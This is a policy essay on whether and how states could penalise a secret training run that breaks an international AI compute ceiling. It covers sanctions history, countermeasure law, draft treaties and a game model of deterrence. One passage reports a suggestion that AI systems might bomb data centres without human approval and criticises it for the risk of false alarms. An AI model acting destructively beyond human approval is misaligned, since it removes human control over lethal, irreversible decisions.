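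Governments have tried to make themselves harder to punish. China's holdings of American government debt fell from about $1 trillion in early 2022 to less than $800 billion in 2025. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. Interest rates and doubts about American finances explain some of this, but the freezing of Russia's reserves gave central banks an obvious reason to want assets that no foreign government could block. These purchases suggest that governments now take the threat of sanctions more seriously, but they also mean that the next sanctions may do less harm.

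In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) thinks that most warnings of a surge in new nuclear states are exaggerated. But he worries that competition between the great powers is intensifying, and that American sanctions and diplomacy are becoming less effective as states insulate their economies and lose trust in American promises. He expects weaker sanctions to matter more for adversaries such as Iran than for allies such as Japan and South Korea, which also depend on the United States for their defence. He also considers how governments might interpret Russia's use of nuclear threats to discourage other countries from fighting on Ukraine's side. A government might conclude that an aggressor with nuclear weapons has only sanctions to fear, a lesson that no sanction can easily undo.

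### Who was in a position to copy the violation

The three cases differ in how many governments were tempted to do the same thing and in how much those governments needed the senders.

| | 1998 nuclear tests | Chemical weapons use | Seizure of territory by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely imitators | Pakistan at once, then a handful of states with weapons programmes | Many states able to make chlorine or older agents, but few with a use for them | Russia itself, and a few states with a strong army and a claim on a neighbour |
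| Their dependence on the senders | High for Pakistan, low for North Korea | Low for Syria, North Korea and Sudan | Moderate for Russia in 2014, high for China, on which the senders also depend |
| Main weakness of the penalty | Too brief | Small, or aimed at disarmament | Small in 2014, and aimed partly at a ceasefire |
| Later violations | Pakistan in the same month, North Korea in 2006 | Repeated use by Syria and Russia, and accusations against a few others | Full-scale invasion in 2022 |

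In all three cases the violation happened again or spread to the most obvious imitator, although Russia waited eight years before its full-scale invasion. This discouraging record partly reflects which violators the cases include. Syria was fighting for its government's survival, and Pakistan believed it was protecting itself against a larger enemy. These were the governments that sanctions were least likely to deter, as one would expect from Miller's argument. Seeing others punished may have deterred less desperate governments, which would not appear in the table.

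Sanctions seem to deter only states that depend on the countries imposing them, and not always then. Such dependence held back many potential nuclear states over several decades, but it did not stop Pakistan in a crisis. Penalties were also lighter or shorter than they might have been when the countries imposing them needed the target, as Europe needed Russian gas in 2014 and the United States needed Pakistan in 2001.

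Few states would be likely to imitate a forbidden training run, because a run on that scale requires a great deal of money, electricity and advanced chips. The likely imitators would resemble the potential nuclear states more than the many countries that could make chlorine. A chip embargo on the first violator might deter states that import their chips, because they would depend heavily on the states imposing sanctions, at least until they could make their own. A state that already makes its own chips would have less to fear from an embargo and would also be among those best able to copy the run.

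How the other parties learn of a secret training run could matter as much as the penalty. Miller argues, in his reply to Saunders and colleagues, that a secretly acquired nuclear arsenal is less likely to provoke imitation than an open test, because rivals are unsure what the state has and politicians can avoid the subject. His example is Israel, which has never openly tested a weapon. China's 1964 test had the opposite effect because it showed that a country with modest industry could build a bomb. To punish a secret training run openly, the parties have to announce that it happened, and probably also that the resulting model was worth the risk. They could limit imitation by publishing proof that the violator exceeded the ceiling without revealing how it trained the model or how well the model works.

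## Whether international law allows penalties without a demand

If the parties to an AI agreement announce that a forbidden training run has taken place and penalize the violator, they will have to give a legal basis for doing so. They can use retorsion, which means unfriendly steps that break no legal obligation. They can take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach. Or they can rely on a treaty or a UN Security Council decision that authorizes the penalty. Countermeasures always require a demand, but the other two sometimes do not.

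### Unfriendly acts that break no obligation

The main rules on responding to breaches are in the articles on state responsibility adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Its draft commentary on the articles gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples of retorsion. Such acts are lawful "whatever their motivation", provided that the sender has not promised the target otherwise. A state could therefore stop selling chips to the violator because it thought the violator deserved it, and would not have to say what would end the ban.

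But many states have made promises about trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, found that an American embargo on Nicaragua broke a friendship treaty between the two countries, but not the customary rule against intervention. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have also promised not to ban exports to one another, though they may do so to protect their essential security interests in a war or "other emergency in international relations". *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes a 2019 ruling on this exception. Russia had restricted Ukrainian trade that crossed its territory, and argued that only Russia could judge whether the exception applied. A WTO panel rejected that argument, but agreed that there was an emergency and let the restrictions stand.

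A secret training run might not count as an emergency. The parties would have a better case if the violator could use the model in attacks, and if they defended a chip embargo as a way to slow the violator's next run. The exception exists to protect security, so it justifies sanctions that constrain the violator much better than sanctions that only punish it.

The parties could also stop performing part of the AI agreement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party commits a material breach, the others can unanimously suspend all or part of the treaty between themselves and the violator without first making a demand. However, White notes in *Countermeasures and Sanctions* that this remedy covers only the treaty that the violator broke. Suspending the whole agreement would also free the violator from the ceiling, so the parties would do better to suspend only its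 benefits, such as access to shared research.

### Why countermeasures need a demand

A state that takes countermeasures breaks one of its own obligations to the violator, so the conditions are stricter. Under Article 49 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), an injured state may take countermeasures only "in order to induce" the violator to meet the obligations that follow from its breach. The injured state must first call on the violator to meet them, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must choose reversible measures as far as possible and end them as soon as the violator complies. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

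The International Law Commission describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment". A sender could therefore suspend a trade agreement until the violator paid compensation, even if that took five years, but could not suspend it for five years regardless of what the violator did. The sender may doubt that the violator will ever pay, as Britain probably doubted that Rhodesia would give way, but it must be ready to end the suspension if the violator pays.

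Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. In 1978 France stopped passengers on the American airline Pan Am from leaving their plane in Paris, because the airline had changed aircraft in London. The United States prepared to ban some French flights. An arbitral tribunal accepted this response because the dispute involved a principle as well as the airlines' losses, even though the ban would have been rather harsher than the original breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected as disproportionate Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, a response to Hungary abandoning a joint dam project, because it had deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

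This test starts from the injury to other states, whereas deterrence depends on what the violator gains. In the invented figures used earlier, a penalty must exceed 60 to make the run unprofitable. If the run has done little measurable harm so far, the parties would have to rely heavily on the principle at stake to justify a countermeasure of that size. They would also commit a breach themselves if their evidence turned out to be mistaken.

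The International Law Commission says that states may take countermeasures to obtain reparation as well as to end a breach. Otherwise, a state could escape countermeasures just by stopping, however serious its breach had been. A 2011 ruling by the International Court of Justice might seem to exclude countermeasures after a breach has ended. Greece had blocked Macedonia's admission to NATO in 2008, contrary to an agreement between them, and argued that Macedonia had broken the agreement first by using a disputed symbol. As White explains, the court held that blocking admission could not be a countermeasure, because countermeasures aim to end a wrongful act and Macedonia had stopped using the symbol in 2004.

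### What the violator still owes

A violator must end any continuing breach and make reparation, and it may have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. Whether a secret training run is a continuing breach depends on the wording of the agreement. If the agreement bans only training above the ceiling, the breach ends when the training does, even though the model remains. If it also bans keeping or using the model, the violator is still in breach for as long as it does either. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly prohibits states from retaining chemical weapons as well as producing them.

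The run must also count as an act of the state. If a private company trained the model, the state is responsible for the training only if it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the run as its own. An agreement could close this gap by requiring each party to prevent such runs on its territory.

A demand can also lapse with time. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but took them home early. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1990, after the three years had passed, so it refused to order their return to the island. It publicly declared that France had broken its obligations and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

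Reparation can take three forms. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, and is required unless it is impossible or far too burdensome. Compensation covers financial losses. Satisfaction deals with injuries that neither of these can repair. It may consist of an admission, an expression of regret or an apology, but it must not humiliate the violator. After Iraq left Kuwait in 1991, it had to pay about $52 billion in compensation, mostly from oil sales, under a scheme created by the Security Council. It finished paying in 2022.

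Assurances of non-repetition are particularly useful after a violation that cannot be undone. In 1999 Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand. A treaty required officials to tell them promptly that they could contact their consulate, but officials had not done so. Germany asked the International Court of Justice for assurances that this would not happen again. The court accepted an American commitment to a programme for informing foreign prisoners. It added that if the United States failed to inform other Germans who then received severe sentences, an apology would not be enough, and the United States would have to allow a review of their convictions.

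After a secret training run, the parties could make the following demands:

| What the violator owes | What the parties could demand | Whether they could check |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the breach, if the agreement bans keeping or using the model | Stop running the model and delete it | Only partly, at known data centres |
| Restitution | Delete every copy | No |
| Compensation | Pay for the extra defences and inspections that the run made necessary | Yes |
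| Satisfaction | Admit the run and express regret | Yes |
| Assurances of non-repetition | Admit inspectors and register advanced chips | Mostly |

The parties may still lawfully demand deletion, because practical difficulty alone does not make restitution impossible. Since they could not verify deletion, they could promise to lift their countermeasures once the violator had taken specified steps that inspectors could check.

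The violator could meet every legal demand that the other parties could check and still profit. Suppose the other parties spent 15 on extra defences and inspections. The violator would owe them 15 in compensation and keep 45 of its gain, because general international law does not recognize punitive damages. Assurances might make a second run harder, but other states would see that the violator had profited from the first. The International Law Commission also thinks it highly unlikely that a state could properly face countermeasures just for refusing to apologize after it had stopped the violation and paid compensation.

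### Which states may respond

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. A breach of a shared obligation injures a state if it specially affects that state, or if it radically changes every other party's position on continuing to keep the agreement. Lawyers commonly cite disarmament treaties as an example of the second case, because each party disarms on the understanding that the others will too. A ceiling on training has the same structure, so every party could probably claim to be injured by a secret training run.

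States that are not injured can demand an end to the breach of an obligation owed to a group they belong to, or to the whole international community. The 2001 articles leave open whether these states can enforce the demand with countermeasures, and Jackson and Paddeu say in *The Countermeasures of Others* that the question remains controversial. They also find no basis in current law for a state to take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state that asks for help.

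This would matter if a state outside the AI agreement made equipment that the violator needed for its chip factories. That state could refuse to sell the equipment if it had not promised to supply it. But if a trade agreement with the violator required the state to allow the sales, a request from the injured parties would not excuse it from doing so.

### How the EU and the UN explain their sanctions

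Governments often justify sanctions in terms that do not fit the law of countermeasures. In 1998, when EU governments banned Yugoslav airlines over repression in Kosovo, Britain had an agreement with Yugoslavia that required a year's notice. It banned the flights immediately, saying Slobodan Milosevic's human rights record meant he had "forfeited the right" to the notice. This sounds more like a claim about what he deserved than an attempt to get him to do anything.

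The EU's sanctions on Russia show a similar mismatch. When it banned imports of Russian coal in April 2022, the EU said it was acting "in view of the gravity of the situation" and in response to Russia's aggression. That explanation describes a serious wrong but contains no demand. When the EEAS defends the import bans under trade law, it says they are designed to stop the aggression. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the war was continuing and the EU also wanted Russia to withdraw. If the breach were already over, however, the EU could not justify sanctions as a way to stop it and would need another forward-looking reason.

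The British government was more open about its aims in 2017, when it said that sanctions could coerce, constrain or send a political message. White objects in *Autonomous and Collective Sanctions in the International Legal Order* that states acting alone have only limited rights of self-help, and that wider powers to impose sanctions belong to organizations such as the UN and the EU. His argument is more convincing for the UN than for the EU, because Russia has accepted the UN Charter but never joined the EU. The EU treaties therefore cannot release EU members from promises they made to Russia.

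The Security Council can act against a threat to peace even if nobody has broken the law. It could therefore impose sanctions over a dangerous training run by a state that had never joined the AI agreement, unless a permanent member vetoed them. But its measures are supposed to give effect to its decisions and to maintain or restore peace, so the Council would have to connect the sanctions to a continuing danger, such as the model's possible use.

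In 1995 the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wrote that sanctions were meant to change a party's behaviour, not to punish it. Hofer (2017), in *Negotiating International Public Policy through the Adoption and Contestation of Sanctions*, observes that sanctions also stigmatize their targets, although lawyers usually concentrate on how sanctions coerce.

### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

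An AI agreement could set out its own responses to a breach, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in Article XII (*Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*). The convention's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, can ask a member to correct a problem by a deadline. If the member fails, the conference of all members can restrict or suspend that member's rights until it takes the necessary action. If prohibited activities may seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures. In particularly grave cases, the conference must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

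Suspension under Article XII therefore depends on a demand, but the demand can be for information about an attack that is already over. Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 after failing to meet such a demand. In July 2020 the Executive Council had given it 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, along with any chemical weapons it still had.

Collective measures do not require an earlier request or a promise to lift them, but the conference can only recommend them. They must also conform to international law, so a member that wanted to break a trade agreement with the violator would still need a separate legal basis. If the parties to an AI agreement want penalties that would otherwise be unlawful, they should authorize them explicitly instead of copying this clause.

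### The objection from sovereign equality

States are legally equal, but punishment seems to place the punishing state above the one it punishes. *The Legacy of Punishment in International Law* traces an older view that any state could punish violations of universal rules. That view declined as lawyers came to think that sovereign states were bound only by rules they had accepted. Hofer argues in *Creating and contesting hierarchy* (2020) that targets of sanctions resent both the stigma and their inferior position, and may start to challenge the order that gives the senders their authority.

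Even countermeasures, which are not supposed to punish, have faced this objection. Jackson and Paddeu quote Brazil's complaint to the UN in 1992 that accepting them "meant denying the equality of States". Latin American countries had reason to worry, since stronger powers had often used minor or invented claims to justify intervening there. A few years later, Argentina answered this kind of concern by arguing that without countermeasures an injured state might be unable to stop a wrong in time. Both dangers are real. Countermeasures help a weak state only if it has something the violator needs, but banning them would leave it with even fewer ways to respond.

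Writing the penalties into the treaty would answer the legal part of the objection, because every party would have consented to them. But even if the same penalties applied to every party, some parties would have more power to impose them. If three members made all the advanced chips, only those three could carry out a chip embargo, and the others could do little if one of the three broke the ceiling. The parties could reduce this imbalance by adding penalties that all of them could impose on any member, such as fines and the loss of votes.

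### What a treaty could authorize

The 2001 articles do not apply to the extent that states have agreed on special rules among themselves, so a treaty can authorize penalizing a violator without demanding anything further from it. The EU already penalizes its own members this way. In 2008, its Court of Justice ordered France to pay €10 million for adopting EU rules on genetically modified organisms late, even though France had corrected this before the ruling.

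The parties to an AI agreement could likewise authorize a fixed suspension of votes, research sharing and chip sales. They could set a fine large enough to cancel the gain from a forbidden run, which ordinary compensation might not do. To collect the fine from a violator's assets abroad, they would each have to waive their assets' immunity from seizure in advance, because taking assets permanently would be hard to justify as a countermeasure.

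The parties could not authorize an attack that the UN Charter forbids, or deprive people of fundamental human rights. They also could not take away the rights of states outside the agreement, so a chip embargo might still breach a member's supply contract with a government that had not joined. A violator could try to escape penalties by leaving the agreement. The parties could prevent this by requiring a year's notice of withdrawal and stating that penalties for earlier breaches continue after a member leaves.

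## When a penalty for a finished AI violation would be worth its cost

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how much computing power a state may use to train an AI model. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union have signed, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Later in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not restrict training either. Research groups have drafted limits on training in some detail, but their enforcement clauses mostly concern violations that someone could still stop.

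### What the proposals would do to a violator

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

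Article XI of the draft agreement deals with suspected violations. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can act to prevent dangerous activities or to "reprimand" the violator. It may require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII. Only the reprimand plainly responds to a finished act. Giving up hardware constrains the violator, and sanctions could serve almost any purpose. The article sets no size or duration for the sanctions.

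Article XII permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes, but only for prevention. A state needs credible evidence that someone "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" forbidden work aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It must also announce what would make it stop, and stop once the threat has gone. The article could therefore justify acting against a finished model that the violator was about to deploy, but not punishing a state for a past training run that no longer threatened anyone.

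The council would also struggle to punish its own members. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it acts by unanimous consensus and starts with only two members, the United States and China. Unless an accused member loses its vote, either country could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection on its own territory. An earlier version of Article XII on the website If Anyone Builds It at least had the council report to a conference of all the parties when it reviewed a protective action, but the later draft leaves this out.

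Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about enforcement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement but cannot switch off one another's AI hardware. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties for a violation, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. If they do not, a state that breaks out successfully may care less about its reputation than it did before.

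*AI 2040 Plan A* is "a recommendation, not a prediction" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China locate almost all AI chips, audit each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country builds its new data centres where the other can easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips in these centres stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its territory.

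In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo called this destruction a last resort against something extremely threatening. For anything less he suggested ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, extra controls or leaving a country out of the Olympics, but he did not offer a scale of penalties. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even letting governments handle each case as it came would improve on the present. That may be true, but a state considering a forbidden run would still have to guess the penalty.

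### Adding a penalty to Gan's game

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a game to work out when two rival countries would keep to a pause in AI development. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance secretly. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. If they do not discover it in time, the cheating country breaks out, meaning it reaches a strategic advantage before its rival can respond.

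Gan's example values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. Cooperation carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a breakout 20 percent and a race 40 percent. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Successful breakout | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
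| Contested race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These values are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control. Compared with cooperating, a successful cheat gains 0.7 and one caught in time loses 1.5. A timely detection rate of about 32 percent is therefore enough to deter cheating, even though more than two-thirds of attempts would succeed.

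Gan leaves out any punishment after a breakout to keep the game small, but a penalty is easy to add. Let q be the chance of timely detection and P the harm that a certain penalty does to a country that breaks out. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − q)(3.2 − P) + q(1.0) ≤ 2.5

If detection never comes in time, q is 0 and P must be at least 0.7, the whole gain from cheating. If q is 20 percent, a penalty of 0.325 is enough. Inspections and penalties can therefore substitute for each other.

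A potential violator will also consider how likely it is to be punished. If it thinks the other parties have only an even chance of imposing the penalty, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect. A breakout might also leave the violator strong enough to ignore them. If that happened in half of all breakouts, and the other parties imposed the penalty in only half of the remaining cases, the violator would expect to bear a quarter of the announced penalty.

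| Chance of timely detection | Penalty needed if certain | If half likely | If half likely, and half of breakouts put the violator out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 0.325 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The largest figure, 2.80, is nearly three times the value the country puts on survival apart from control. A trade embargo is unlikely to do that much harm. If every successful breakout put the violator out of reach of punishment, no penalty would deter it, and only timely detection would help.

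A believable penalty could still be valuable because it would let the parties spend less on monitoring. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, each country must spend about 0.86 on monitoring to deter a breakout. A certain penalty of 0.325 would cut this to about 0.50. The penalty would also help the agreement last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up, and inspectors have less time to find it. Without a penalty, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating after month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. With the penalty, they could afford monitoring until about month 31.8, when the end of the pause is too near for a breakout to succeed. Halving the price of monitoring would have the same effect.

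But the country left behind after a breakout has a payoff of only 0.6, and punishing the violator would reduce that further. It therefore needs a reason from outside the game to punish, such as preventing enough later violations to make up for the loss.

Gan also considers a much riskier case, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. In that case, a country that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it for about the first six months. A penalty that did not involve racing, such as an embargo, would again give the rival a reason to fear detection.

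### Five conditions that change the value of punishing

In the game, every breakout is equally useful and every penalty is a single number. In practice, the value of punishing depends on whether the advantage is decisive, whether other states can still affect further training or deployment, how many states could copy the violation, whether the violator controls supplies the others need, and whether it stays under inspection.

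Whether the violation is decisive matters most, because that determines whether a penalty will hurt the violator. Overtaking a rival is not always decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader after a year. If the leader waits until the pause ends and then resumes at full speed, it still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. The follower's lead matters only if the follower can use it before then. A penalty could still hurt such a follower, and would come while it had years of trade and research to lose.

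Sanctions may have much less time to work under Plan A, where computing power keeps growing while governments hold back software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. On the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a runaway burst of AI progress would then happen about 25 times faster, so progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. Sanctions usually need months to do serious harm, so the violator might have its decisive advantage before it missed a single shipment of chips.

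If the advantage is not decisive, the other parties can often slow the violator's next run. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that could add no chips for a year would end the year with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. In Gan's model, its own research would go half as fast. Excluding a violator from shared research might slow it more than an imperfect chip embargo would, but only if it was still behind, because a leader has little to learn from the others. Gan estimates that halving the growth of a follower's research capacity would add only 1.3 months to the year it needs to catch up with a paused leader, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's discoveries would add 2.9 months.

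The other parties can also limit deployment by refusing to buy services based on the forbidden model and keeping it out of their own networks. This would hurt a violator that wanted to sell access to the model, but would have little effect on one that wanted to use it for military planning or to build a better model in secret.

The number of possible imitators depends heavily on where the parties set the ceiling. A training run at twice MIRI's limit would take about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips roughly two months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000, so a thousand would cost about $31 million. Dozens of governments and many companies could afford that. If the ceiling were near the level of the most advanced models of 2026, only a few countries could exceed it. The parties therefore have more to gain from punishing the first violator to deter others when the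 ceiling is low, though they would also have far more places to inspect.

Punishing a country can hurt the countries that impose the punishment if they depend on it for supplies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that American data centres depend on components made in China. If the United States punished China and China stopped shipping them, the United States would have trouble building the data centres it needed to catch up. China depends on foreign suppliers too. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. Governments could make retaliation less damaging by stockpiling components or finding other suppliers, but they would probably have to do so before anyone breaks the agreement.

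A violator that stays under inspection is easier to deter from a second run. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching that run in time, and a penalty of 0.325 is enough to prevent it if the penalty is certain to be imposed. If the first penalty leads the violator to expel the inspectors and the chance falls to zero, the next penalty must be more than twice as large. A heavier first penalty is therefore worthwhile only if the extra harm justifies the risk of losing the inspectors. Often it will not, particularly late in a pause, when a secret programme can catch up faster. In Gan's example, such a programme needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later.

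### A middle power and a superpower

Under these conditions, the answer is very different for a small breach by a middle power and a decisive one by the United States or China. A small breach would be a government with a modest AI industry training a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, twice MIRI's limit. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Better training methods might make the new model more capable than DeepSeek-R1, but it would hardly let a middle power dominate anyone. A decisive breach would be the United States or China using a hidden cluster to produce a model far ahead of everyone else's, with the others finding out when it is already running.

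| | Middle power at twice the limit | Superpower with a large secret lead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advantage decisive? | Almost certainly not | Possibly, and the others may not know for months |
| Can the others affect further training or deployment? | Yes, through imported chips, shared research and foreign customers | Only partly, since it has its own chip industry and probably hidden copies of the model |
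| Who could copy it? | Dozens of governments, and many companies | Mainly the other superpower |
| Does it control supplies the others need? | Usually not | Yes, such as chips or parts for data centres |
| Would it stay under inspection? | Probably, to keep its access to chips and AI services | Doubtful |

Punishing the middle power is worthwhile by almost every measure. Its gain is small, so the penalty can be small too. If the run was worth 0.1 more to it than complying, a penalty of 0.2 would deter a similar government, even one that expected only a 50% chance of being penalised. The others could impose this with little loss to themselves by suspending chip licences and access to shared research for a year. They would also have plenty to withhold, because other countries follow the rules under Plan A in exchange for benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists these as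 data centres, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it produces. Many governments would watch whether a violator kept them.

A middle power that supplies something essential would be an exception. The others would have to be much more careful with the Netherlands, for example, because it has a monopoly on chip-making machines. They would probably do better to offer it a short penalty and an early return to full membership.

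Punishing the superpower is worth much less. If, in Gan's example, the chance of timely detection is 20 percent, half of breakouts put the violator out of reach, and other states punish only half the time, those states would have to threaten a penalty of 1.3 to deter such a breach. That is nearly twice what a breakout gains. Raising the chance of timely detection from 20 to 32 percent would deter it equally well, without anyone having to confront a superpower after it had won. Before a breach, therefore, most of the money and political effort should go into detection.

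Destroying the violator's data centres might not help either. Forethought thinks a country that planned a breakout would copy its model and methods elsewhere before anyone could attack. If the United States were the violator, China would also have to accept losing its own new data centres, and would probably end up further behind. Forethought calculates that under Plan A, China's computing power would be about half of America's by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything except their reserves, that share would fall to a tenth.

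Kokotajlo accepts in the interview that rivals might not carry out the threat. He answers that they would if they were frightened enough, and that if they were not, the danger was probably tolerable. But governments' fear depends on how dangerous they judge a new model to be, and they may be badly wrong. A confident violator could also present a dangerous model as safe until it was too late to respond.

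After a decisive breach, other states could still refuse to buy from the violator, protect their own networks and bargain over how it used the model. They might also condemn the violator publicly and keep a few inexpensive sanctions in place, so that nobody could claim they had accepted the training run. A broad embargo would be hard to justify because it would cost them a great deal when they most needed money for their own defences, and the only state it could deter from copying the breach would probably be racing to catch up already.

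Many breaches by a superpower would fall between these two cases. One of its companies might train a model at three times the limit and gain a few months on its competitors. The state would then have a lot to lose and no decisive advantage to protect it. Penalties between superpowers are probably most useful here, because they can still hurt the violator and both sides still want the agreement to survive. The other parties may not know at first which kind of breach they face, so they can begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending the violator's access to shared research, while experts test what the model can do.

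An agreement that only punished middle powers would soon look like two countries policing everyone else. One remedy is for each party to pay a deposit before the agreement starts. A superpower might place money or gold with neutral countries, and lose it if inspectors certified a forbidden run. The other parties would not have to collect anything from a state that had just become much stronger. Plan A applies a similar idea to data centres, but a deposit is easier to divide into small amounts than data centres are, and taking it does not destroy part of the world economy. The difficulty is finding a holder that would pay out against a superpower's wishes, though several holders in different countries would be harder to intimidate than one.

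### Setting the penalty before anyone breaks the rule

The size of a penalty should depend on how much the run was worth to the violator and how likely the run was to escape detection. Certainty matters more than severity. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching a run in time, a certain penalty of 0.4 deters it, while a penalty of 0.6 with only a 50 percent chance of being imposed does not. A moderate penalty that treaty members will accept could therefore deter more than a harsh one that they will argue about.

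The penalty should also rise with the size of the run. Under a flat penalty, a state that exceeded the limit slightly would face no greater penalty for exceeding it a hundredfold. A treaty could impose a fixed penalty for any forbidden run and increase it with each doubling of computing power above the limit. It could add a further penalty for concealment, because a state that admits a breach within days gives the others more time to respond.

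The parties could also reward compliance. Gan shows that an agreement is easier to sustain if both countries commit to the same safety research. In the example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. It also lowers the penalty needed to deter a breakout when there is no chance of timely detection, from 0.7 to about 0.6. If the parties can withhold the shared research from a violator, losing access to it also serves as a penalty.

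Automatic penalties partly solve the problem of states losing the will to punish, but they should inflict only harm that the parties can reverse. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. The review of Plan A explains that false alarms are a particular danger here because experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can show that a nuclear missile is in the air.

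A safer kind of automatic penalty is a permission that lapses. Chip licences could expire every three months unless inspectors certified that the holder had complied. A violator would then lose its licence unless the other parties acted to spare it. The codes in Plan A work the same way but much faster, since the chips stop working when the codes stop arriving. Forethought warns that a violator might secretly disable that mechanism, so the parties should not rely on it alone.

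The evidence has to show who was responsible as well as what happened. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where all of China's chips are, so a hidden cluster might belong to a smuggler or a company rather than to the state. Even if the treaty held governments responsible for runs on such clusters, it could set a much smaller penalty for a government that helped find the cluster, shut it down and prosecute the people who ran it. A government that obstructed inspectors would face the full penalty.

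The body that establishes the facts should not need the accused state's consent. Under MIRI's draft, technical staff could investigate a suspected violation by the United States or China, but the council on which both sit would decide whether it had happened. Instead, a panel of experts could hear the accused state and then certify the facts by a large majority, with experts from that state excluded from the vote. Governments would decide on any larger penalty. The panel could keep its detection methods secret, since a violator that knew them would hide the next violation better. It would not have to depend on inspectors alone, because MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and lets the United States and China gather their own intelligence.

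The terms for ending a penalty should match its purpose. MIRI's rule that protective actions stop when the threat does makes sense for measures that constrain the violator, but it would be a mistake for penalties because a state could finish its training run, promise to start no more, and have the sanctions lifted while keeping everything it had gained. A treaty could instead divide the penalty into a fixed part, which the violator serves whatever it does next, and a part that ends as soon as the violator admits inspectors and accounts for its chips. The fixed part could not count as a countermeasure, so the treaty would have to explicitly authorize it wherever imposing it would break other promises to the violator.

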